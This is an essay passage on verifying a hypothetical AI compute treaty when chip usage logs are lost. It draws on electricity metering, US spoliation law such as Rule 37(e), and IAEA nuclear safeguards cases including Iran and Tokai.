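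An estimate of computing from electricity is as sensitive to the conversion rate as the restaurant's assessment was to the 14%. Chips can often run more efficiently at lower power. If the 500 chips kept 70% of their speed on half the electricity, they could do 40% more work with the same 310 MWh, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. If they reached only 35% of their peak speed at full power, as in much real training, they would have done about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The inspector could measure computing per unit of electricity on the site's logged chips during the same 90 days, which would avoid the mistake HMRC made with Shere Khan's later till data. But to rule out a forbidden run, the inspector would have to assume that the chips ran at their most efficient setting.

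The meter would also miss power from a generator or from a battery charged elsewhere. The more serious gap is that the meter covers only one building. If the operator had moved the 500 chips elsewhere on day 20 and kept them running, the bill would be the same as if they had failed, so the inspector would still have to count the failed boards.

The meter is more useful for disproving a false account. If it had shown 20,700 MWh, about 1,400 MWh would be left for the missing chips, or at least 800 MWh after allowing for the 3% error. Chips that failed on day 20 could have used only about 310 MWh. The gap would be evidence that something in the building had run without a log, though the inspector would still have to find out what.

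## US spoliation law: what a court may infer from lost evidence

Tax and emissions rules each cover one kind of record. The law of spoliation, whose leading case is older than the United States, is more general and covers evidence that one side in a court case has destroyed, lost or refused to produce.

In 1722 the Court of King's Bench in London decided *Armory v Delamirie*. Armory, a chimney sweep's apprentice, had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith, Delamirie, for a valuation. According to Quimbee's *Armory v. Delamirie*, a summary for law students, the goldsmith's apprentice took the jewel by deceit and refused to return it. Armory sued for its value, which nobody could measure without the stone.

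The Chief Justice told the jury to "presume the strongest against him" unless Delamirie produced the stone and showed that it wasn't of the finest quality. According to the old law report, quoted in Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, jewellers testified to the value of the best stone that would fit the empty socket, and the jury awarded that amount.

In *Armory*, the jury could not presume a stone too big for the socket. A chip's top speed similarly limits how much computing a missing log could cover, so counting every missing chip-day at full speed is close to the method in that case. But Delamirie's shop had taken the stone and could presumably have produced it, while an honest operator whose chip has burned can't produce the log. Much of modern American spoliation law concerns when a court may treat a party who is unable to produce evidence like one who refuses to.

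### When the duty to keep evidence begins

Companies routinely delete old data, and they can be punished for it only if they had a duty to keep it. Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, explains that in US federal courts this duty begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. LG Uplus, which scrapped its servers 16 days before the Korean privacy regulator opened an investigation, would have had a harder time under this test, because a judge would have asked whether the company could foresee proceedings rather than whether they had started.

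Chip operators would also have a duty under the treaty or statute that required the logs. American courts don't automatically treat a breach of such a duty as spoliation, but the breach can help the other side. If a company knew about the duty and normally followed it, a judge may infer that the breach was deliberate. The duty can also show that the company should have expected a lawsuit from the people the duty protects. In *Grosdidier*, a 2013 case about a job applicant, the employer had negligently destroyed interview notes that a regulation required it to keep for a year. The appeals court held that the applicant was entitled to an inference against the employer. An inspector could make a similar argument about usage logs, which exist only so that inspectors can read them.

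### Rule 37(e), step by step

Since 1 December 2015, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has told federal judges what they may do about lost "electronically stored information". A chip's usage log would fit that description. The judge works through these steps:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it expected or was already in a lawsuit. The rule itself creates no duty to preserve, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) points out.
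2. The party lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. Its motives don't matter here, and the steps needn't be perfect. A flood may excuse the loss, but the judge can ask whether the party knew of the risk and protected against it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace the information from another source.
4. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
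5. If the party lost the information on purpose, to stop the other side from using it in the case (the rule calls this "intent to deprive"), the judge may go further. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party. None of this requires proof that the loss harmed the other side.

A court might well find that an operator failed to take reasonable steps if it kept all its backups in the same room as the originals, as the Daejeon data centre did with a third of its backup units. Hiring a contractor to store the data wouldn't necessarily help. Joseph describes courts penalising a party that stopped paying the firm storing its data, after which the firm deleted the data.

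Rule 37(e) applies only when the lost information can't be replaced. If an operator smashed 4,000 chips to destroy their logs, and copies turned up on a server, the rule wouldn't apply. Joseph notes that a judge might still punish the attempt under other powers, for instance if it broke a court order. It would be better for a chip treaty to penalise the attempt directly, since the operator's next attempt might succeed.

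The measures for curing harm would be useful to an inspector who suspects only carelessness. A judge can let the jury hear how the evidence disappeared, treat certain facts as established, or stop the careless party from making a particular argument. An inspector could likewise refuse to accept an operator's unsupported account of what its dead chips had been doing. But under the official note to the rule, judges should not use these milder measures to achieve the same effect as the severe ones. Treating every missing log as a period of full-speed computing might have that effect if it alone put an operator in breach of the treaty.

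In the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, Rule 37(e) is probably also the only basis on which judges can penalise lost electronic evidence. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Significant Sanctions Ruling by the Ninth Circuit Rejects Inherent Authority* (2024) interprets *Gregory v. Montana* as a strong signal of this.

### Whether carelessness should count

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a careless loss of evidence could justify an adverse inference. The Second Circuit held in *Residential Funding* (2002) that negligence could be enough. Several other circuits agreed, while the rest generally required bad faith. The 2015 rule rejected the *Residential Funding* holding for electronic evidence.

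The committee that drafted the rule argued that people destroy evidence on purpose because they expect it to hurt them, so deliberate destruction suggests that the evidence was unfavorable, while careless loss does not. A careless technician is as likely to forget to copy the logs of permitted jobs as those of forbidden jobs. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian example, a purely careless loss does not change the odds of concealment.

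Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone* quotes a different reason from *Residential Funding*, that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". This reason concerns who should bear the loss of evidence, whatever that evidence contained. The operator, not the inspector, chose where to store the logs and how many copies to make.

An operator planning a secret run could exploit a rule that excuses carelessness by putting the chips in the building with the worst sprinklers, hiring the cheapest contractor and not making backups. In principle that is still intent to deprive, but it would be hard to prove because nobody would have written down the reason.

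The difference shows up in the penalty needed to deter concealment. In the earlier example of a year-long run with a $2 billion penalty, charging $3.3 billion for an unexplained loss was enough if inspectors rejected half of all excuses. Suppose they had to prove intent and could manage it only one time in ten. The penalty would then have to be

(0.9 × $2 billion − $126 million) / 0.1 ≈ $17 billion

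which is more than five times the price of a fleet of 100,000 H100s.

Punishing carelessness would also punish honest operators, because anyone running a large fleet will be careless somewhere every quarter. Delaware's Court of Chancery takes a middle course. Its rule, in *Chapter V · Depositions And Discovery*, allows the severe measures if a party acted "recklessly or with the intent to deprive". A chip operator might be reckless if it kept its only logs in memory that a power cut erases, even though an inspector had warned it about the risk. Forgetting one backup probably wouldn't qualify.

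### The log and the chip can fall under different rules

Rule 37(e) covers only electronic information. For physical objects, each circuit still uses its older law, and the Second Circuit expressly left *Residential Funding* in place for them in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025).

The law on physical objects can be much harsher. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a man sued over an alleged defect in a car that was destroyed, perhaps through negligence, before General Motors could examine it. The Fourth Circuit held that dismissing his claim could be justified whatever his state of mind, because the company could no longer defend itself properly.

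A dead accelerator is a physical object that contains electronic information, and a court may treat the loss of each differently. Suppose an operator in New York carelessly shreds a crate of boards before anyone has examined them. The other side would have to prove intent to get a presumption that the logs recorded forbidden training, but might have to prove only negligence to get a presumption that the boards would have shown hammer marks instead of a failed power circuit. Hammer marks would suggest that someone had destroyed the logs deliberately, so the second presumption could help to prove the intent required for the first. No court seems to have decided whether a party could use the presumptions this way.

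Greater leniency about lost electronic records makes some sense, because they often exist in several places and losing one copy may do no harm. That reason is weak for a log stored only in the accelerator's own memory, since the log is about as easy to lose as the board. A treaty could avoid this problem by applying one standard to both the log and the board.

### How courts infer intent

In *Hoffer*, a man said that police in Yonkers, New York, had used excessive force by shocking him with a taser while he lay on the ground. An officer testified that he had used the taser twice during the arrest and that each use generates a video. The first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's own log contained a single eight-second entry from the time of the arrest.

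The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could hold the missing video against the police, and the Second Circuit agreed. There wasn't enough evidence that the first video had existed, since both uses might have fallen within the same eight seconds. The officers had also openly testified to two uses, which didn't suggest a cover-up. Hoffer's best evidence came from his girlfriend, who said she saw an officer holding a USB drive and heard the officer say, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did." The appeals court held that the judge could discount her account.

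The court also held that the complaining party must show that the other side more likely than not intended to deprive it of the evidence. The stricter "clear and convincing evidence" standard is for matters such as deportation or ending someone's parental rights. A finding that a state had cheated on an AI treaty could lead to sanctions or worse, so governments might well insist on the stricter standard.

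For a court to draw an adverse inference, a party must have destroyed the data to keep it from the other side, not just deliberately done something that destroyed it. An operator that shreds failed boards to protect its customers knows that this will destroy the logs too. Under *Hoffer*, that knowledge alone wouldn't justify an adverse inference. To cover this case, a treaty would need to ban the shredding itself, as the draft treaty's seventh paragraph does.

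In *Alyssa Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group LLC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a judge's decision to dismiss a discrimination case after the plaintiff deleted text messages. Jones, a former waitress, had sued a bar owner. She appeared to have abruptly stopped texting people she had been messaging almost daily, and a forensic company found that she had deleted messages to co-workers while keeping others from the same period. A witness had a screenshot of a relevant message that was missing from Jones's phone. After the judge ordered Jones and her witnesses to hand over their phones, she and one witness got new phones and never produced the old ones. The Ninth Circuit named timing, active steps to delete evidence and selective preservation as signs of intent.

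Courts may also infer intent when a party ignores its duty to preserve evidence for a long time. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes a case in which the construction company Skanska made no effort to preserve data from employees' phones for at least seven months after telling staff to keep relevant records. The court found "no cogent explanation, apart from bad faith". But in a case involving Actelion Pharmaceuticals, a judge refused to find intent because it was "just as likely" that whoever approved the deletion hadn't been paying attention.

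### Whether a statistical shortfall could prove intent

An inspector who finds 1,900 missing logs against a baseline of 1,000 may have only a statistical argument for concealment. In *Jones*, the forensic expert, Kuchta, compared how many messages pairs of phones had sent and received over time, and looked for digital traces of deletion. He couldn't say how many deletions were intentional, and the field had no standard method for such an analysis, but the Ninth Circuit called his method sound. A court would therefore probably let an expert testify about a shortfall in chip logs, even if the expert couldn't say which chips the operator had destroyed.

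Text messages seldom delete themselves, so Kuchta's comparison was evidence that someone had deleted them. The judge in *Jones* also had the screenshot and the new phones. Chips do break on their own, so if more logs are missing than the expected failure rate explains, the cause could be a bad batch of chips rather than concealment. Allman stresses that a judge may not tell a jury to presume, from the loss alone, that the lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, although the jury may weigh the loss with the other evidence.

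The "more likely than not" standard leads to a similar answer. The alarm in the worked example multiplies the odds of concealment by 80, so the alarm alone would meet that standard only if more than about one operator in 81 was concealing something. This calculation ignores bad batches, which would raise that threshold.

The shortfall is much stronger evidence of intent if it is selective. Kuchta could compare pairs of phones because both ends of a conversation should have a record of it. An inspector could compare chips that train a model together in a similar way, because they constantly exchange results. If the logs of 900 chips from one connected group are missing while neighbouring groups lost about ten each, and the failures began the week after a surprise notice, both the selectivity and the timing are evidence of intent.

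A court may also consider how the operator responds to the loss. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, an executive had deleted an unknown number of emails and urged others to do the same, and the company refused to pay a small fee for an expert to assess the damage fully. The judge counted this towards a finding of intent. An operator that refused to let a laboratory examine its dead boards would be in a similar position. If it sent every board and the laboratory found the same corroded part in most of them, the shortfall would be little evidence of intent.

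### An inspector is not a party to a lawsuit

A regulator that sued an operator in US federal court would have to follow Rule 37(e). A statute or treaty could set a different standard for an inspector's own findings, and there are good reasons to do so.

Courts have powers that most inspectors lack. The judge in *Jones* could order people to surrender their phones, and charged Jones and her lawyer $69,576 when they didn't comply with orders about the messages. The most severe penalties also work because the spoliator wants something from the court. Jones, for example, lost her claim. A state that has finished training a forbidden model may have nothing similar to lose if it only wants the inspector to leave it alone.

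A court also has to rule for one side, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. An inspector can instead leave the question open, as nuclear inspectors do when they report that they are unable to reach a conclusion.

The biggest difference is that Delamirie needed to produce only one stone, while a chip operator has to show that no forbidden training took place anywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of various kinds, since opening one laboratory to inspectors doesn't rule out a second.

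Harack and colleagues list three ways verification deals with this. Inspectors start with a state's declaration, which contains specific claims they can check. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also rely on computing power being finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the less is left for anything hidden.

The last of these attaches a definite consequence to a missing log. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 9 million chip-days. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 1.16 million of them, so an operator that accounts for about 87% of its chip-days has shown that no such run took place on those chips in that period. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 11,600 chip-days, so the operator would have to account for 99.87% to rule it out.

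If inspectors accept its failure dates, the honest operator in the worked example accounts for 99.5%, even with no dead chip readable. It could clear itself of the larger run by a wide margin, but not of the smaller one, however careful it had been. This accounting also doesn't cover unregistered chips. Harack and colleagues warn that a country could make chips in secret, though the money and skilled people it puts into declared production would leave less of both for secret production.

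## Nuclear safeguards: broken seals, lost camera footage and missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to weapons. Most countries have agreed to declare all their civilian nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declarations. Nuclear inspectors, like future inspectors of AI chips, work among governments that distrust each other, and their recording equipment sometimes breaks.

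Inspectors can't constantly watch every container of plutonium, so they rely on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered the material since they last verified it. The IAEA has rules for what to do when that record has a gap.

### How seals and cameras stand in for inspectors

Suppose inspectors measure 50 drums of plutonium powder in a storeroom. Measuring them all again next month would be slow and expose the inspectors to more radiation, so they put a seal on the door and point a camera at it. If the seal is unbroken and the camera shows nobody entering, the old measurements are still valid.

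The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes two kinds of seal. A passive seal has no electronics, and inspectors identify it by its number and unique markings. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of cable and logs every opening and closing, with cryptography to protect the data. An active seal is fairly similar to a chip that keeps a usage log, since both sit in the operator's building and inspectors have to trust their records. Inspectors also examine the container and the cable, because someone could cut into the container and leave the seal intact.

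Where measuring the material again would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two measures, such as a seal and a camera. This works best if they don't fail for the same reason. If each device fails in 2% of inspection periods and the failures are independent, both fail in one period out of 2,500. But if a power cut disables both in 0.5% of periods, both fail in at least one period out of 200. A passive seal works well with a camera because the seal needs no power. A backup kept in the same building as a chip's log is a poor second measure because both can be lost at once, as the Daejeon fire showed.

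Some IAEA cameras and sensors also send reports on their own condition, so staff can notice a fault before the next visit. Others send their recordings to the IAEA and keep a backup copy inside the device. If a fire destroys the device, the IAEA already has most of the record.

### When a seal breaks or a camera stops

1. If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the IAEA normally has to hear about it by the fastest means available.
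2. If a second device was working, inspectors can usually rely on that.
3. If neither device gives a reliable record, inspectors measure the material again.
4. If they can't measure it, the question stays open, and the IAEA may report that it can't reach a conclusion.

The third step, verifying the material, settles most cases. The IAEA says that this provides the final answer, and that an anomaly in a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that material is gone. If all 50 drums are there and contain the right amount of plutonium, inspectors can account for it without working out who broke the seal. They may still want to know, because the IAEA treats evidence of tampering with its equipment as a possible anomaly in itself.

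### The cameras at Karaj

In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running, but Iran held on to the footage and said it would hand it over only if the United States lifted its sanctions.

Four of the cameras were in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged the workshop, and Iran then removed the cameras. Inspectors examined them in September and found one destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's storage medium was missing.

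The IAEA asked Iran to find the storage medium or explain what had happened to it, and to allow new cameras at the workshop. Iran at first refused the new cameras, saying it was investigating whether the attackers had used the old ones to plan the sabotage. The IAEA rejected that idea. The two sides agreed on replacements in December. That month Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, publicly called the disappearance strange. The matter appears to remain unresolved.

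The attack explains the smashed camera but doesn't show what happened to the storage medium. The blast may have destroyed it, or Iranian investigators may have kept it. An inspector of AI chips could face the same problem after a real fire if the boards were found but one memory chip was missing.

New cameras couldn't replace the missing footage from June to December, so the IAEA had no way to establish independently how many centrifuge parts the workshop had made in those months.

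The gap grew in June 2022, when Iran removed 27 more cameras after the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors criticised it for not cooperating with an inquiry into uranium traces. About 40 others stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them. Grossi warned that after three or four weeks the IAEA would be unable to reconstruct the record. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges and some of their parts, and couldn't restore it. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but couldn't tell from that how many Iran had made.

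### Uranium that nobody has checked since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for safety reasons. This chronology comes from Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published in Persian.

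Before the strikes, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA measures such stocks in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the amount is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Iran's stock contains up to

440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg

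of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi similarly said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that this didn't mean Iran had a bomb.

The IAEA's requests have been fairly consistent since then. In November 2025 it asked Iran for a "special report" on the location and condition of the material and the damaged sites, and called the report "indispensable". Countries must submit such a report if they lose more than a set amount of material, or if the arrangements for seals and cameras change unexpectedly. They must do so even if someone else caused the damage.

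Iran did let inspectors visit undamaged sites after signing an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo in September 2025. That agreement lasted until 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution and Iran declared the agreement dead. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran in a letter that, without reports and access, it wouldn't be able to conclude that nobody had diverted the material. By June it was calling the checks "long overdue" and treating the lack of access as a matter of compliance as well as concern, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*

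Grossi reported in November that the IAEA is "not able to conclude" that all of Iran's declared material has stayed in peaceful use, the outcome the letter had warned of. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors also can't locate 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of the bombed sites. By November, nobody had verified the 60% uranium for 17 months. For planning purposes, the IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium compounds into metal bomb components takes one to three weeks if the necessary equipment exists and works.

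The IAEA has no continuity of knowledge to restore for an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. It planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Counting what is there now wouldn't show what had been there before. Inspectors would have the same problem with a chip that had never been registered.

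Iran blames the attackers for the situation. In a September 2026 note published by Mehr News Agency, Iran's mission in Vienna said the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. It has since said it can't discuss restarting inspections while the US president threatens Iran's nuclear sites. A second war began in February 2026, and those sites have been hit again.

This argument has some force. The strikes did drive the inspectors out, and a country that reveals where its uranium is may be telling its enemies where to bomb. But the IAEA maintains that Iran can't suspend the agreement under any circumstances, and the strikes don't explain why Iran hasn't supplied even a written account. The draft AI treaty would create a similar problem, since it lets states disrupt each other's forbidden work. A government might honestly fear that its chip register would be used as a target list.

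As of mid-November, neither side had given way. In September, the Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Iran had ruled out normal monitoring "under the present circumstances". Grossi was asking Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

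### The test for missing material

Seals and cameras are less useful where material is constantly moving through pipes and tanks, as it does in a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. There, the IAEA also relies on accounting. For each period, it calculates the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, takes in 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If staff measure 115 kg, the MUF is 5 kg.

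Some MUF is normal because no measurement is exact. For plants that extract plutonium, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1%. For 300 kg, that is 3 kg, so a MUF of 5 kg is about 1.7 standard deviations from zero. The usual limits are two or three standard deviations, so this plant would pass.

An inspector must also know whether the test could detect a loss large enough to matter. The IAEA sets that amount in advance, at 8 kg for plutonium, regardless of how precise a plant's instruments are. The table uses plutonium figures for two Japanese plants from *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, published by CNIC, a Japanese campaign group. It assumes one material balance for all of each plant's plutonium, a 1% measurement error and a 1% false-alarm rate.

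| Plant | Plutonium separated | Standard deviation | Alarm above | Chance of noticing an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 6 kg | 78% |
| Rokkasho, planned tests | 3,500 kg | 35 kg | 81 kg | 2% |

At the larger plant, someone could remove enough plutonium for several bombs without setting off the alarm. CNIC points out that losses too small to matter in one year can add up to a significant quantity over several. The IAEA therefore also adds up the MUF from successive periods, as the chip inspector did with missing logs from successive visits. Japan's government replies that seals and surveillance also cover the plants, but CNIC considers the material balance the core of the system.

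The IAEA applies a stricter rule to items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods in sealed assemblies: the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. Accelerators are countable too, so a missing board would need an explanation however large the fleet. Inspectors can only estimate how much computing the accelerators did, as they can only estimate the amount of plutonium in pipes.

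### Tokai's missing 206 kg

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected. The shortfall was nearly 26 significant quantities, or about 3% of the 6,890 kg that the plant had extracted since 1977, according to Dawn. The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium illegally, as The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported.

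About two months later, the government had explained most of it. The figures in the table come from The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The last column roughly describes how an outsider could check each one.

| Explanation | Plutonium | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg | Sample the waste |
| Radioactive decay | 29 kg | Calculate it from known half-lives |
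| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg | Measure the tubes, if that is still possible |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 kg | None |

The IAEA endorsed these findings. It had already said in January that it was confident nobody had diverted any plutonium, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. It expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own independent data.

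The 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities. Whether it is suspicious depends on the kind of measurement error. A 1% standard deviation on the original estimate of about 7,100 kg is 71 kg. If the plant made the same error every year, for example because of a badly calibrated instrument, the 59 kg is less than one standard deviation and needs no special explanation. If each year's error was independent, the errors would have partly cancelled out. The standard deviation over 25 years would then be only about 14 kg, less than a quarter of the 59 kg.

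Both calculations are rough. The 206 kg was a gap against an estimate of how much plutonium the spent fuel would yield, not the MUF for a single period, and that estimate had its own error. But an uncertain chip failure rate acts like an error that repeats every year, because more data of the same kind doesn't average out either one.

Waste was the biggest explanation for the missing material at Tokai, and a sceptic could also object to that. The IAEA warns that an operator can hide a theft by overstating how much material went into waste, if nobody verifies the amount. The IAEA could verify it at Tokai. It had inspected the plant since 1977, and in 1996 Japan agreed to random sampling of the waste already transferred to storage tanks. An operator that blames dead chips for its missing logs is making the same kind of claim, so an inspector would want to check a random sample of the boards.

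Missing plutonium had turned up at Tokai before. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in an anti-nuclear group's newsletter, reports that officials admitted finding 154 pounds (70 kg) as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line. A spokesman said they had never expected so much to remain stuck there. This case was separate from the 206 kg, but it was also resolved by finding the material.

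### A verdict between compliance and violation

The IAEA has several categories for an unexplained problem, and most of them don't accuse anyone:

- A "safeguards implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up.
- A "discrepancy" is a mismatch in the operator's records, or between the records and what the inspectors, seals or cameras observed. If nobody can explain it, the IAEA may determine that material is "unaccountably missing".
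- An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that prevents the IAEA from drawing a conclusion. One example is failing to meet an inspection objective "regardless of the reason".
- "Non-compliance" is a violation of the agreement.

The phrase "regardless of the reason" allows a response to lost records without proof of bad faith. A court applying Rule 37(e) must find intent before it can presume that lost evidence was unfavourable. The IAEA doesn't presume anything about the missing uranium, but it doesn't clear Iran either. Tabnak's introduction to Grossi's report also says that the report doesn't prove that Iran diverted uranium to weapons.

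The Board had already found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's attack. That finding was based on other evidence: Iran had broken its agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites.

After an open verdict, the state also has to report what happened and give inspectors access so that they can establish the facts again. If its explanations aren't good enough, the IAEA may ask for a special inspection, which can go beyond the places inspectors normally see. After every inspection, usually within 60 days, the IAEA tells the state in writing about any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved, so the state can answer before suspicion builds up. An IAEA guide for states (2014) gives worked examples of resolving a discrepancy, but it has no legal force.

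A treaty on AI chips could use the same kind of verdict. An operator with 3,000 missing logs against a baseline of 1,000 would have to present every dead board, accept more inspections and start new logs on its remaining chips, without being declared guilty or cleared.

The weakness of nuclear safeguards is that they can't force a case to be resolved. Iran's has remained unresolved for a year, despite demands, resolutions and a referral to the Security Council. Other states can also act before the inspectors reach a conclusion. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Under an AI treaty, a finding of "unable to conclude" could be nearly as dangerous to an honest operator as an accusation if its rivals were already inclined to assume it was cheating.

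### Past computing can't be measured again

Re-measurement works for uranium because the material still exists. If inspectors found all 440.9 kg under the rubble at Isfahan, at the expected enrichment, the 17-month gap in the record of that stock would hardly matter, because none of that uranium could have been used in a bomb.

Finding a chip doesn't settle what it did. Suppose an operator's 1,000 H100s went without logs or inspections for the same 518 days, from 13 June 2025 to 13 November 2026, and then all of them turned up in working order. They could have done

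1,000 × 518 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

in the meantime, about 45 times the draft treaty's limit for a single run. The inspector could start a new record that day but couldn't reconstruct the old one by examining the chips. The trained model could be on a disk anywhere, and the operator could have made copies.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty when they need to know what a machine made, as with the centrifuge parts from Karaj, but they have some ways to learn about past activity. They wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and analyse the dust, where single particles can reveal what people handled in the building. At some research reactors, they continuously measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor produced, which can reveal whether someone used it to make undeclared material.

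The cooling-water method has a close equivalent for chips, because electricity and cooling records can put an upper limit on how much computing took place. Nuclear inspectors who lose both a seal and a camera can usually still check the material itself. Chip inspectors would have nothing equivalent, because training leaves no physical residue, and although they might find the trained model, a careful operator would have moved it. The operator would therefore have to be keeping electricity and cooling records already when the usage log is lost.
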